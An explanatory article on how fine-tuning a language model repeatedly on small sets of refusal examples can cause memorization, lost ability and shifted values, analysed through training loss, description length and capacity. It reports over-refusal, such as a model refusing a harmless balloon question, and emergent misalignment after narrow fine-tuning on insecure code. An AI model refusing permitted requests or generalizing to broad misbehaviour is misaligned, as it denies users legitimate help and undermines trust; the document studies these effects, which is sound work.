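# Repeated fine-tuning examples: when memorizing them costs a language model general capabilities and values

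## What repeated fine-tuning does to a model

Developers first train a large language model to predict text from an enormous corpus, a stage called pretraining. They then fine-tune it on far smaller sets of examples so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. The most common method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce given responses to given prompts. When good examples are scarce, developers show the model the same ones several times, and with enough repetition the model can recite them. Researchers disagree about whether and why this memorization harms abilities and values that the examples don't cover.

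Suppose a developer collects 300 harmful requests, writes a polite refusal to each, and fine-tunes a chat model on the 300 pairs for thirty passes. A user then asks the model how to blow up a balloon, gives it a competition maths problem, and asks whether it is ever right to break a promise to a dying friend. Nothing in the training pairs resembles these requests. The model may respond exactly as it did before, or it may refuse the balloon question, get the maths wrong, or answer the moral question with a guarded lecture instead of the argument it used to give.

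Each refusal in this case is a safety demonstration, a training example that shows the response wanted for safety reasons. The set has 300 unique examples, with each counted once however often the model sees it. The model trains for thirty passes, or full runs through the set, which most papers call epochs.

### From one update to thirty passes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. During SFT the training program feeds in a prompt *x* together with the desired response, and checks how much probability the model gave to each token of that response. The loss adds up the shortfalls:

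$$\text{loss}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{1}{p_\theta(r_i \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})}$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, *n* for the number of tokens in the response, *r*ᵢ for the token at position *i*, and *r*₁ to *r*ᵢ₋₁ for the response tokens before it. A token the model gave a probability of one half adds about 0.7 to the loss, one given a probability of one in a hundred adds about 4.6, and one given a probability of 1 adds nothing. The sum usually covers only the response, not the prompt (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026, *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*). The loss depends on the response's wording and includes no measure of harm, so a good refusal worded differently from the training response would score badly.

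The program next computes the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss. It then moves all the parameters a short step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the length of the step. One such step is a gradient update, and the total number of them is the update budget. With one example per update, thirty passes over 300 examples make 9,000 updates. Developers often average the gradient over a batch of examples, which sharply reduces the number of updates. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, trained reasoning models on 1,000 safety examples for five passes in batches of 128, or only about 40 updates. Passes and updates therefore need separate counts, because a model can see each example many times and still receive few updates.

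A model uses the same parameters to answer every prompt, so an update made for one example also shifts its predictions on others. Ren and Sutherland (2025) call this influence "learning dynamics" in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. Raising the probability of an apology after a question about bombs tends to raise it after some other questions too. Without this spillover, training on the 300 refusals would not help the model refuse a 301st harmful request, but the same spillover can also make it apologize when asked the balloon question.

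On the second pass, the model trains on the same responses with parameters that have already moved towards them. Each token's effect on the update is proportional to the gap between the probability the model gives it and 1, so tokens that the model already predicts contribute little. The model presumably learns the stock phrases in a refusal set first. One example of such a set is DirectRefusal, 1,000 refusals that Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) adapted from an older public collection for *Safety Tax*. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), every example has the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!", where the model would normally reason, so the model trains on that sentence a thousand times in one pass. That leaves later passes to teach the details that differ between examples, such as which refusal mentions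 the law and which one offers a helpline. No general rule predicts those details, so the model can get them right only by memorizing them.

Kopiczko and colleagues measured how quickly a model memorizes long worked solutions to maths, coding and other problems. The top prediction of a 7-billion-parameter model matched 75.7% of the response tokens after one pass, 92.2% after eight, 98.0% after sixteen and 100% after thirty-two. The number of unique examples made hardly any difference. They did not measure refusals separately, so applying these figures to the opening case is an inference. But short refusals resemble one another more than long worked solutions do, so a model trained for thirty passes at a similar learning rate would very probably memorize all 300.

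As the training loss approaches zero, the loss on unseen examples often starts to rise. In *FictionalQA* (2025), which used invented documents, the loss on unseen texts fell at first and then rose. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (Ruan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a test with 300 unique examples, all graduate-level science questions with worked answers. The test tracked perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. On unseen questions, perplexity went from 4.8 before training to 4.5 after two passes and 40.5 after ten. Accuracy on the same questions was 21.6% after two passes and 25.0% after ten. A rising loss shows that the model has become confident in wordings other than the reference wording, but it is weak evidence that the model has lost an ability.

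### How far the model moves, and how developers hold it back

Some developers update every weight in the model, which is called full fine-tuning, while others train an adapter, a small set of added weights, and leave the original weights fixed. The usual kind of adapter, LoRA, adds a low-rank matrix *BA* to a weight matrix *W*, where *B* and *A* are long thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 trainable weights, compared with 16.8 million in the original matrix. Huang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues trained all the weights, whereas Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, used adapters, so their results on refusals are not directly comparable. Ruan and colleagues saw perplexity on unseen problems rise earlier under full fine-tuning than with adapters.

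A common measure of how far training has moved a model is the KL divergence between its output probabilities before and after:

$$D_{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The sum runs over the possible next tokens *v*, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. Suppose the original model opened its reply to the balloon question with "Sorry" one time in a hundred, and the fine-tuned model does so half the time. If all other openings are grouped together, the divergence is about 1.6 with the fine-tuned model as *P* and 0.64 with the original as *P*. Papers differ in which direction they use.

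Developers can also limit these changes with replay, mixing earlier or self-generated data into fine-tuning to preserve earlier behaviour. If the 300 refusals were mixed with thousands of ordinary questions and the model's previous answers to them, an update that made those answers less likely would raise the loss. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) compares plain SFT with a related method, self-distillation fine-tuning, in which the model trains on answers it writes itself. The loss is the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and those of a slowly updated copy that is also shown the demonstration.

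### Four outcomes

Forgetting is the loss of abilities or behaviour a model had before fine-tuning, and retention is keeping them. Joshi and colleagues measure forgetting as average accuracy on earlier tasks after training minus the average before. Their tasks fall into nine categories, including code, mathematics and the refusal of harmful prompts. This average is useful for choosing a learning rate, but it is too coarse for the opening case. It can hold steady while accuracy in one category collapses, and none of the nine categories tests whether the model refuses harmless requests.

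The maths problem tests for lost ability. Huang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on DirectRefusal for five passes and scored harmfulness and ability separately. Harmful answers to dangerous prompts fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average accuracy on three maths and science tests also fell, from 63.4% to 32.5%. It is unclear what the model lost. Every training example had one curt sentence in place of reasoning, so the model may have stopped reasoning at length but kept its knowledge.

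Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. In Kim and Kim's example, a Llama model that they had fine-tuned on ordinary refusals declined to answer the balloon question and advised caution when handling balloons. Over-refusal can increase while ability barely changes. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model refused 1.6% of a set of harmless prompts before training on STAR-1 and 36.4% after. Wang and colleagues found that the same model's average score on five reasoning benchmarks fell from 60.4% to 57.4% after STAR-1 training.

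Detecting a loss of variety requires putting the same question to the model many times and comparing the replies. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, confirm that the range of outputs narrows after SFT, and attribute this to both the neglect of rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and the forgetting of earlier knowledge. But the narrowing is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) measures how often two responses to one prompt coincide, and finds that limited data can leave a model either too uniform or too varied compared with the source of the data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) likewise finds that the same training method gives different results on different data. A model that faithfully copies 300 near-identical refusals will sound repetitive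 when it refuses, because the examples themselves are uniform. This becomes harmful if its answers to other questions become uniform as well.

The moral question is whether fine-tuning changes a model's values or character. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad behaviour in one narrow domain starts behaving badly more broadly. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training on insecure code, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the implied intent seems to matter more than the code. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across test questions. Some of it may also be superficial. In *An Emergent Mirage*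 (2026), a few good examples appeared to cure misaligned models almost at once, but the researchers traced most of the cure to differences in response length.

All of those experiments used bad examples, whereas a refusal is meant to be a good one. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values the AI company Anthropic intends for its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith argue that well-meant rules carry a similar risk. A model taught to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't help the person, might generalize to being the kind of entity that puts protecting itself first. This claim reflects Anthropic's own understanding of training, and the document provides no experimental evidence for it.

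These outcomes are easy to confuse. A model that refuses a maths problem scores zero, which looks like lost ability on a benchmark. A model that has picked up a stock moralizing phrase may seem to have different values. Telling these outcomes apart usually requires reading the responses.

### Why safety sets are small and reused

Good responses to harmful prompts are much scarcer than the prompts themselves. Wang and colleagues gathered 529,816 harmful prompts from 18 sources and had 40,961 left after removing duplicates. A reasoning model was given the relevant safety policy and wrote a response to each prompt. A second model graded the responses on three criteria, and only 2,368 got full marks on all three. The researchers cut these to 1,000 to keep a balance of topics and sources. Developers also have little reason to write more. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites an earlier finding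 that when refusals make up about 5% of the training data, that is often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

Research groups also reuse each other's example sets. Kim and Kim drew their 256 safety examples from a public set and mixed them with 1,024 general ones. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) used STAR-1 and its harmless companion examples, about 2,000 in all, in a comparison of methods. It doubled the number of passes to make up for the set's small size.

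Thirty passes is still a lot by current standards. Huang and colleagues used five, as did Wang and colleagues. Outside safety, Kopiczko and colleagues list two passes for Olmo 3, over more than two million examples, and fifteen for LIMO, a small curated reasoning set. Not every safety dataset is tiny, either. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude models on about 10,000 transcripts, roughly 30 million tokens, in which the assistant declines to take an unethical shortcut. They later used a version with about 85 million tokens.

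### Four explanations of the damage

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, suspected that memorizing repeated text takes up much of a model's capacity, meaning the maximum number of bits its parameters can store about its training data. On this view, a model forgets because the memorized text displaces what it learned before. Joshi and colleagues blame large updates, above all those caused by a high learning rate, which can change a model much more than the new task requires. Other researchers, whose work is surveyed in the essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, hold that training favours the simplest rule that fits the data. If so, the harm would depend on whether "refuse whatever sounds alarming" is simpler than "refuse to help with serious harm". Kopiczko and colleagues argue that repetition is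 harmless or even useful, because their models reasoned better as they memorized more and forgot no more than models that saw a larger set once.

These views suggest different remedies for the developer with 300 refusals. If the model lacks capacity, a larger model should suffer less from the same training. If step size is the problem, a lower learning rate should help at any model size. If the model is learning the simplest rule that fits the data, it should help to add harmless questions that sound alarming, each with a helpful answer, so that the crude rule no longer fits. The capacity view also requires a way to count the bits in the stored examples, and the simplest-rule view requires a way to count the bits in the rule and its exceptions.

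## Memorization and compression measured in bits

Comparing a set of memorized refusals with a general rule for refusing requires a common unit. The standard unit in information theory is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The training loss already measures information and can be converted to bits by multiplying by a constant.

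### Loss as a code length

Suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of a language model. Both have the 300 harmful prompts from the opening case, but only Alice has the refusals, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. Because their copies give the same probabilities for the next token, they can agree on a code that uses short codewords for likely tokens and long ones for unlikely tokens.

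Bob has to know where each codeword stops, so no codeword may be the beginning of another. A one-digit codeword therefore uses up half of all possible messages, a two-digit codeword uses up a quarter, and a codeword of *k* digits uses up 2⁻ᵏ. These shares can't add up to more than 1. Neither can probabilities, so the natural choice is to give each token a share equal to its probability *p*, which makes its codeword

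$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p} = -\log_2 p \ \text{ bits}$$

long. A token with a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and a token with a probability of one in a hundred costs about 6.6. (Real codewords have whole numbers of digits, but coding many tokens together brings the average very close to the formula.) Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, trace this reading of the loss to Shannon's source coding theorem: no code has a shorter average length if the probabilities are right. If they are wrong, the average number of wasted bits is the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the model's.

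The fine-tuning loss has the same form but uses natural logarithms, so dividing it by 0.693 converts it to bits. Once the model has memorized all 300 refusals, Alice needs to send Bob almost no bits to convey them. But Bob can decode her message only if his copy of the model has memorized them too, so his copy must already have received that information.

### The two-part code

A two-part code counts both costs. Alice first sends a rule, which could be a whole model, and then sends whatever the rule leaves unexplained:

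$$L_{\text{total}} = L(\text{rule}) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{\text{rule}}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here *x*ᵢ is a prompt and *y*ᵢ its response. Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, the best rule is the one with the smallest total. Adding a bit to the rule lowers the total only if it removes more than one bit from the second part. A lookup table gains nothing by this standard, as DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, because it cuts the second part to zero but lengthens the first by the same amount.

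Suppose, using invented numbers, that memorizing one refusal takes 40 bits and stating a general rule that predicts every refusal takes 5,000 bits. Memorizing *n* refusals takes 40*n* bits, which is fewer than the rule takes whenever *n* is below 5,000 / 40 = 125. Memorizing 100 refusals would therefore take 4,000 bits, fewer than the rule, but memorizing 300 would take 12,000 bits, more than twice as many as the rule.

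A real rule for refusing would not predict every word. If it left 10 bits of each refusal's wording unpredicted, it would save only 30 bits per example, and the break-even point would rise to about 167 examples.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether neural networks switch solutions at the dataset sizes this arithmetic predicts. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. The digit's shape determined the answer, and its colour was an easy but less reliable clue. Each image also carried a watermark from a bank of arbitrary patterns, which could predict the answer well, but only if the network had memorized the patterns. The researchers estimated the bits needed to learn each clue and the bits each clue left unexplained, then used these to compute the dataset size at which a network should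 change clues. The predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976 across configurations.

The networks switched gradually, not abruptly as the theory predicts. More data also did not always help. Networks moved from colour to shape as the dataset grew, but in the watermark experiments they later abandoned shape for the memorized patterns, because with enough data those patterns saved more bits than they took to learn. Marty and colleagues varied the number of unique examples and trained image networks from random weights, so applying their result to refusals in a pretrained language model is an extrapolation.

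A simpler demonstration comes from Hopfield networks, which store patterns and return the stored pattern closest to an input. Abudy, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum Description Length Hopfield Networks*, drew each digit on a 9 × 9 grid and produced up to thirty noisy copies of it. When a network had a memory slot for every copy, it stored the copies along with their noise. The researchers then minimized the bits in the stored patterns plus the bits needed to reconstruct the copies from them. In one of their encodings, a new black-and-white pattern takes 81 bits and each corrected pixel takes 7, so a copy that differs from a stored digit in five pixels takes fewer bits to describe as a correction than as a new pattern. Under this objective, the networks usually kept about as many patterns as there were digits, and the patterns closely resembled the clean originals. With only a single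 image, though, the objective gave no advantage to storing anything other than the image itself.

### What repetition changes

Repeating an example adds almost nothing to the number of bits needed to store it. DeMoss and colleagues give the limiting case of a string of *N* ones, which a program about log *N* bits long can print. Similarly, Alice could send 300 refusals once and add "thirty times each". But repetition multiplies the loss a model avoids by storing a detail, because a detail it hasn't stored adds bits of loss on every pass.

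The invented numbers can be extended to count the loss on every pass, with 10 bits of wording per refusal that the rule does not predict:

| Solution | 100 examples, 1 pass | 100 examples, 30 passes | 300 examples, 1 pass | 300 examples, 30 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorize every refusal | 4,000 | 4,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Learn the rule, store no details | 6,000 | 35,000 | 8,000 | 95,000 |
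| Learn the rule and store the details | 6,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |

The thirty-pass columns measure training pressure, since Alice would never send the same response thirty times. In this illustration, the number of unique examples determines whether learning the rule saves bits, and the number of passes determines whether storing the leftover details does. With 300 examples and thirty passes, the solution with the fewest bits includes both the rule and the exact wordings. With 100 examples, it has no rule, however many passes the developer runs. If the same 9,000 updates used 9,000 different refusals, memorizing them would take 360,000 bits, compared with 95,000 for the rule and its details.

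A model with a high memorization score may therefore still have learned the intended rule. A developer would need to test it on new prompts to find out.

### Sharing a fixed budget

The two-part code assumes that there is room for everything. A model without enough room has to store some things approximately, and rate-distortion theory describes the best it can do. In the notation of Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, the rate-distortion function is

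$$\mathcal{R}(D) = \inf_{Z} \ I(X;Z) \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbb{E}[d(X,Z)] \le D$$

*X* is the original information, *Z* is the stored version, and *d* measures the error from using *Z* in place of *X*. *I*(*X*;*Z*) is the number of bits of information that *Z* contains about *X*. The rate-distortion function gives the fewest bits that keep the average error at or below *D*. Its inverse, the distortion-rate function, gives the smallest average error possible with a given number of bits.

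For a Gaussian source, meaning numbers drawn from a bell curve, a standard formula gives the smallest average squared error. With a variance of 1 and *R* bits per number, it is 2⁻²ᴿ, so each extra bit divides the error by four. Consider two independent sources of this kind that share a budget of *R* bits, as a toy model of new examples and old knowledge. Errors on the first source count 100 times as much, as they might if training showed it 100 times as often. The best split minimizes

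$$100 \cdot 2^{-2R_1} + 2^{-2R_2} \quad \text{with} \quad R_1 + R_2 = R$$

At the best split, moving a sliver of a bit from one source to the other must bring no gain. The benefit of a little more storage is proportional to each source's weighted error, so the two weighted errors must be equal:

$$100 \cdot 2^{-2R_1} = 2^{-2R_2} \quad \Rightarrow \quad R_1 - R_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 100 \approx 3.3 \text{ bits}$$

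With 4 bits in all, an even split leaves an error of 0.0625 on each source. The best weighted split gives the favoured source about 3.66 bits and the other 0.34, which raises the other's error tenfold to 0.625, more than half the error with nothing stored. With 20 bits, the neglected source's error also rises tenfold, but only from about 0.000001 to about 0.00001. With fewer than 3.3 bits, the favoured source gets all the bits.

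A weight of 30, representing thirty passes, would shift the balance by about 2.5 bits and multiply the error on the neglected part by about 5.5. In this toy model, crowding out does noticeable harm only if capacity is scarce. Whether a few hundred refusals could make it scarce depends on how many bits each parameter can store.

The model understates how much ordinary fine-tuning can damage old knowledge, because its objective includes that knowledge with a weight of 1. Replay does something similar, but plain SFT on refusals gives the old knowledge no weight. Updates can then damage it even when the language model has plenty of spare capacity, because the damage does not raise the loss. Forgetting alone is therefore poor evidence that a language model has run out of capacity.

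*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) treats a well-trained language model as if it were solving a knapsack problem, filling its limited capacity with whatever reduces the loss most per bit. When web text is mixed with a dataset dense in facts, the facts become worth learning only when the dataset's share of the mixture or the model's size exceeds a threshold.

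In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) prove that a model without enough room to memorize a random list of facts minimizes its loss by giving every true fact the same high confidence. It also gives that same confidence to a fraction *q* of false claims. This requires log₂(1/*q*) bits of memory per fact. Guo and Li also trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on 15,145 random strings. The information the networks stored was within about 12% of the theoretical minimum for the observed errors. Putting more weight on recognizing the true strings improved recall, but the networks then accepted many more false ones.

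The same formula applies to over-refusal only if a model memorizes harmful prompts as a random list, without learning the shared meanings that would let it recognize new ones. If such a model used 3.3 bits for each listed prompt, it would refuse a tenth of harmless prompts as firmly as the harmful ones. With 10 bits per prompt, it would refuse about one in a thousand.

### A network's complexity as it memorizes and then generalizes

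In some experiments, a network trained repeatedly on the same examples first memorizes them, answering them perfectly but failing on new ones. Much later in training, it begins to answer new ones correctly. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking. DeMoss and colleagues measured how many bits a network needed at each stage.

One study trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 113, in which 57 + 92 gives 36 because the total wraps around after 112. For addition, the training set held a fifth of the 12,769 possible equations. A lookup table for the answers to those training equations would need about 17,400 bits, whereas the rule for addition is short.

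Compressing the weight file directly reveals little, because most of its contents are noise from the random starting point and from training. The researchers therefore compressed each network by discarding some detail. They replaced weight matrices with lower-rank approximations where this saved space, rounded the weights to a coarse grid, and then ran an ordinary file compressor, bzip2. They searched over the rank and grid spacing for the smallest file whose loss on the training data stayed within a fixed tolerance of the original network's. In rate-distortion terms, the file size is the rate and the change in loss is the distortion. This method produced files 30 to 40 times smaller than direct compression did.

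In networks trained with regularization, which discourages needlessly complicated weights, the compressed size rose during memorization, then fell as accuracy on new equations improved. Without regularization, the size stayed high and the networks never generalized. The rise and fall also appeared at other tolerances. A falling file size is good evidence that the network has become simpler, because the file is a short description of the network, but a large file is weaker evidence of complexity, since a better compressor might have shrunk it further.

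These results are evidence against the idea that repetition must leave a network in a memorizing state. But modular addition follows an exact rule, so a network that learns the rule no longer needs a lookup table. No such rule produces the exact wording of 300 refusals. Even a model that had learned the right rule for when to refuse would still have to memorize the wording to reach zero training loss, so its complexity might never fall in the same way. The networks also started from random weights, so they had no earlier abilities to lose.

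Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on modular division and found that some generalized without first memorizing the training set, although they had more than enough capacity to memorize it. They compared how long a network took to learn division with how long it took to memorize an equal number of bits of random answers. The model size at which memorization became faster tracked the size at which grokking began, though with a consistent offset.

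Larger networks memorized faster because the same data filled less of their capacity. In Song and Ye's fitted curve, memorizing random answers took about 15 passes through the data when the answers filled 2% of capacity and about 3,100 when they filled half. If something similar holds for language models, a large model would memorize a small safety set quickly because it has capacity to spare. Fast memorization would then be poor evidence that the set was crowding out anything else.

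### Counting bits from the training curve

Nobody can easily compress a model with billions of parameters at every stage of training. Prequential coding, short for "predictive sequential", estimates the bits from the losses that training already produces. Alice encodes the first refusal with the original model and sends it to Bob. Both then train their copies on it in exactly the same way, and Alice encodes the second refusal with the updated model. By the end Bob has all the refusals and an identical fine-tuned model, although Alice never sent a single weight. The total cost is the sum of the losses on each example just before the model trains on it:

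$$L_{\text{preq}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

When a model learns a pattern quickly, only a few examples take many bits to encode. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) applied prequential coding to image networks, retraining them at intervals instead of after every example. This compressed the labels of a standard set of handwritten digits to 4,100 bits, about 2% of their original size. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) also treats the learning curve of a fine-tuned language model as a prequential code length.

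This total includes information about the particular examples as well as whatever the model learned from them. Donoway and colleagues separate out the generalizable part by subtracting the bits that the final model would need for the same number of new examples. They call the result excess description length:

$$\text{EDL} = L_{\text{preq}} - n \cdot L_{\text{test}}$$

Only the first pass enters *L*<sub>preq</sub>, but later passes change the final model and therefore *L*<sub>test</sub>, the model's average loss on a new example. If the labels are random, excess description length is zero on average, because nothing learned from one label helps to predict another. It can become negative after too much training. In Ruan and colleagues' test on 300 science questions, the rise in perplexity on unseen questions corresponds to an excess description length of about −3 bits per token. A negative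 value, like the rise in perplexity, is weak evidence of lost ability.

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead subtracts the final model's loss on the training examples. The remainder, which the paper calls the prequential regret, includes both memorized details and general patterns. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes the same subtraction to estimate how much information a model holds, but treats it as a heuristic and a crude starting point.

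Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 300 refusals that take 30 bits each to encode on first exposure, or 9,000 bits in total. After thirty passes, each new refusal takes 20 bits and the old ones take none. The excess description length is 9,000 − (300 × 20) = 3,000 bits, and the regret is 9,000 − 0 = 9,000 bits. The difference of 6,000 bits is the gap between training and test loss over 300 examples, a rough measure of what the model memorized without learning to predict new refusals. Neither the excess description length nor the regret includes damage to maths or moral reasoning, because neither calculation involves those tasks.

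Yang and colleagues also prove that, on average, the regret is at least as large as the description length of the trained parameters. That length depends on how unusual the parameters are among all those the same training procedure could have reached from the same inputs with different labels. The fewer sets of labels that would produce the parameters, the longer their description.

The theorem requires the final model to give its training labels a probability at least as high as the probability of inferring those labels from the parameters alone. This condition fails if the model has barely learned the labels. According to Yang and colleagues, it can also fail under strong memorization, when the parameters almost uniquely identify the labels. Thirty passes over 300 refusals could well cause such memorization, so the guarantee may not hold in the case where a developer would most like to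 use it.

The researchers also tested how well the regret predicts the gap between training and test performance. Across 540 image networks trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset, the correlation was 0.92. The researchers left language models to future work.

### Limits of counting bits

Training does not minimize description length, because the fine-tuning loss covers only the second part of the two-part code and includes no penalty for the bits in the model's weights. Developers can't easily add one, because description length changes in jumps as the weights change and so has no useful gradient. Common forms of regularization penalize large weights instead, but a small weight can still hold a lot of information in its later decimal places.

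In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) show how much this difference can matter. They built small networks that generated simple artificial languages perfectly, then optimized them further under different objectives. One language consisted of strings of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s, and its perfect network took 139 bits to describe. An evolutionary search that minimized description length kept a 139-bit network. When the search used a standard penalty on squared weights instead, it ended with a 600-bit network whose test loss was 11.4% above the optimum. The researchers also tried gradient descent with the standard penalties on three of the languages, and it too moved the networks away from the perfect solution.

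Marty and colleagues found a close match in their image experiments, which suggests that ordinary training can still behave roughly as if it favored solutions that take fewer bits. A developer can use the two-part code to hypothesize about what a model will learn, but the artificial languages show that training may settle on a longer and worse solution even when it starts from a perfect one.

The number of bits needed to learn a rule also depends on what the model has already learned. The example's figure of 5,000 bits might be right for a network that starts from random weights, but a chat model has already been trained on many refusals and arguments about harm, so it may need fewer. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining reduces the bits needed for complex solutions in this way. Donoway and colleagues distinguish teaching a model a new ability from eliciting one it already has. They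 report that first teaching a model a skill that a task depended on reduced the information needed to learn the task by a factor of ten to a hundred.

If a pretrained model already had 1,000 equally plausible ways of responding to the prompts, and one of them was refusing to help with serious harm, selecting that one would take only about 10 bits. A single well-chosen example might be enough. The general rule would then take fewer bits than memorizing even one 40-bit refusal, so the threshold of 125 examples would no longer apply. But a rule of refusing everything that sounds alarming could take just as few bits to select, and 300 refusals with no harmless prompts among them would fit both rules equally well.

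## The view that repeated examples use up limited capacity

According to the capacity view, memorized examples crowd out older knowledge once a model's parameters are nearly full. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) write in *Forgetting in Language Models* that "models pretrained close to saturation cannot absorb new information without overwriting prior knowledge."

On this view, fine-tuning a model for thirty passes over 300 refusals is a concern mainly if the model is small relative to the amount of text it has already learned. The view comes from experiments that repeated text during pretraining, when the models were still acquiring the abilities that memorization might weaken.

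### Repeated text in pretraining

Hernandez and colleagues trained a family of models on 100 billion tokens each. Most of the text appeared once, but a tenth of the tokens came from a much smaller set that was used repeatedly. In the best-known case, this set was 0.1% of the data, or 100 million tokens, and appeared 100 times. A model with 800 million parameters trained this way predicted new text only about as well as a model of 340 to 400 million parameters trained without repeats.

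They explain with a short sum why training would accept such a bad bargain. Suppose that a model trained without repeats has an average loss of 2.0 per token. If it memorizes the repeated tenth perfectly, its loss on the rest can rise to 2.2 and the average still improves:

$$0.9 \times 2.2 + 0.1 \times 0 = 1.98 < 2.0$$

The larger the share of repeats, the more the loss on the other text can rise before memorizing stops lowering the average loss. If repeats made up 1% of the tokens, the loss on the rest could rise only to about 2.02 before that point. With a small enough share, a model may not memorize the repeats at all. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, a 70-million-parameter model saw each of 320,000 invented biographies about 3,000 times, mixed with four times as much web text, and recalled almost none of them. Plain fine-tuning on refusals includes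 no competing text, so the model memorizes the refusals regardless of what else it loses.

In Hernandez and colleagues' experiments, an intermediate amount of repetition did the most damage. The researchers suspect that a repeated set in this range is small enough to memorize but large enough to take up much of the model's capacity. The model couldn't memorize a large set that it saw only a few times, and it kept learning general patterns from it. Memorizing a tiny set that the model saw thousands of times took little capacity. The loss on new text therefore falls, rises and falls again, a pattern known as double descent. It could also start rising midway through a single training run.

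Hernandez and colleagues fitted the lower and upper edges of the damaging range with a power law,

$$E = k N^{a}$$

where *E* is the number of passes over the repeated set and *N* the number of parameters. The lower edge has *k* = 4.2 million and *a* = −0.56, and the upper edge has *k* = 51 million and *a* = −0.50. For 800 million parameters this gives a range of about 43 to 1,800 passes. For 175 billion, the size of GPT-3, it gives about 2 to 120. The researchers caution that the exact edges are noisy.

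This formula can't be applied to the 300 refusals. It would put thirty passes inside the damaging range for any model with about 1.5 billion to nearly 3 trillion parameters, which covers most chat models, but it comes from long training runs in which repeats made up a large, fixed share of the data. If a tenth of a 100-billion-token run is text seen thirty times, the repeated set has about 333 million tokens. At 100 tokens each, 300 refusals have 30,000 tokens, about 11,000 times fewer. Kopiczko and colleagues go further and argue that pretraining's rule of avoiding repeats does not carry over to fine-tuning on long worked solutions.

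### Damage to copying

Repetition hurt some abilities much more than others. In one comparison, a model trained with repeated examples performed like a model 1.15 times smaller on ordinary new text, but like one three times smaller at copying text from earlier in its input.

Hernandez and colleagues traced this to induction heads. Attention heads let a transformer use information from earlier tokens, and induction heads are the ones that use it to continue a pattern. If "Mrs Okonkwo" appears early in a document and "Mrs" appears again later, an induction head finds the first "Mrs" and raises the probability that "Okonkwo" comes next. Finding the earlier occurrence is called prefix matching, and models trained on the damaging amounts of repetition did less of it. A model that has memorized a passage can predict the next word without finding an earlier occurrence, so the repeated text presumably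 did less to train prefix matching.

This result fits the capacity view only loosely. If memorized text only took up space, we would expect a broad decline, like that of a smaller model. The loss was threefold in copying but small elsewhere, which suggests that training also changed how the model predicts text, from working things out from context to reciting what it had memorized.

A chat model has already developed its induction heads by the time a developer fine-tunes it on refusals. Hernandez and colleagues did not test whether repeated refusal examples weaken those heads. If they do, the model might misquote a document or get a name from the prompt wrong, and tests of maths and over-refusal could easily miss these errors.

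### How much of the damage is lack of room?

Hernandez and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens, so the small models received far more training per parameter than the large ones. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, redid the experiment on models with 34 to 344 million parameters and increased the number of training tokens with model size, usually using about 20 tokens per parameter. A tenth of the tokens were again repeats, and the researchers varied how often each repeated document appeared, up to 20,000 times.

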